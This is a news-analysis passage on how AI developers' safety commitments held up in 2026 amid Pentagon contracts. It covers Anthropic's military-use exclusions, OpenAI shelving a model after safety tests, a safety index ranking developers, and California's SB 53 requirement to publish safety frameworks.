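Anthropic kept its two exclusions, but they cover less and less military work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude on its classified systems. The exclusions do not apply to the models replacing it. Even while the exclusions applied, Anthropic could not tell whether the military was obeying them. Biddle reported that Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether Claude had played a part in a particular American airstrike on Iran.

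OpenAI says it kept control over the filters, and it also kept its March clause on purchased data. Developers have also kept their commitments to test models for dangerous abilities, and in some cases have expanded them. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its summer index because the company had broadened its tests and worked with a range of outside testers. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in safety tests, seven months after signing with the Pentagon, so accepting the military's terms evidently did not stop it from holding back a model.

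xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms early, and it fell from fourth place to seventh in the same index with a failing grade. But France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed too, and neither was under pressure from Washington to drop its safety commitments. Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add safety controls of their own.

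Safety frameworks are now the hardest commitment to abandon, because California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow one since January 2026. A company can still rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and the law does not require the framework to include a promise to pause. Anthropic's current framework still describes when the company should slow development, but the company no longer promises to stop if competitors keep going.
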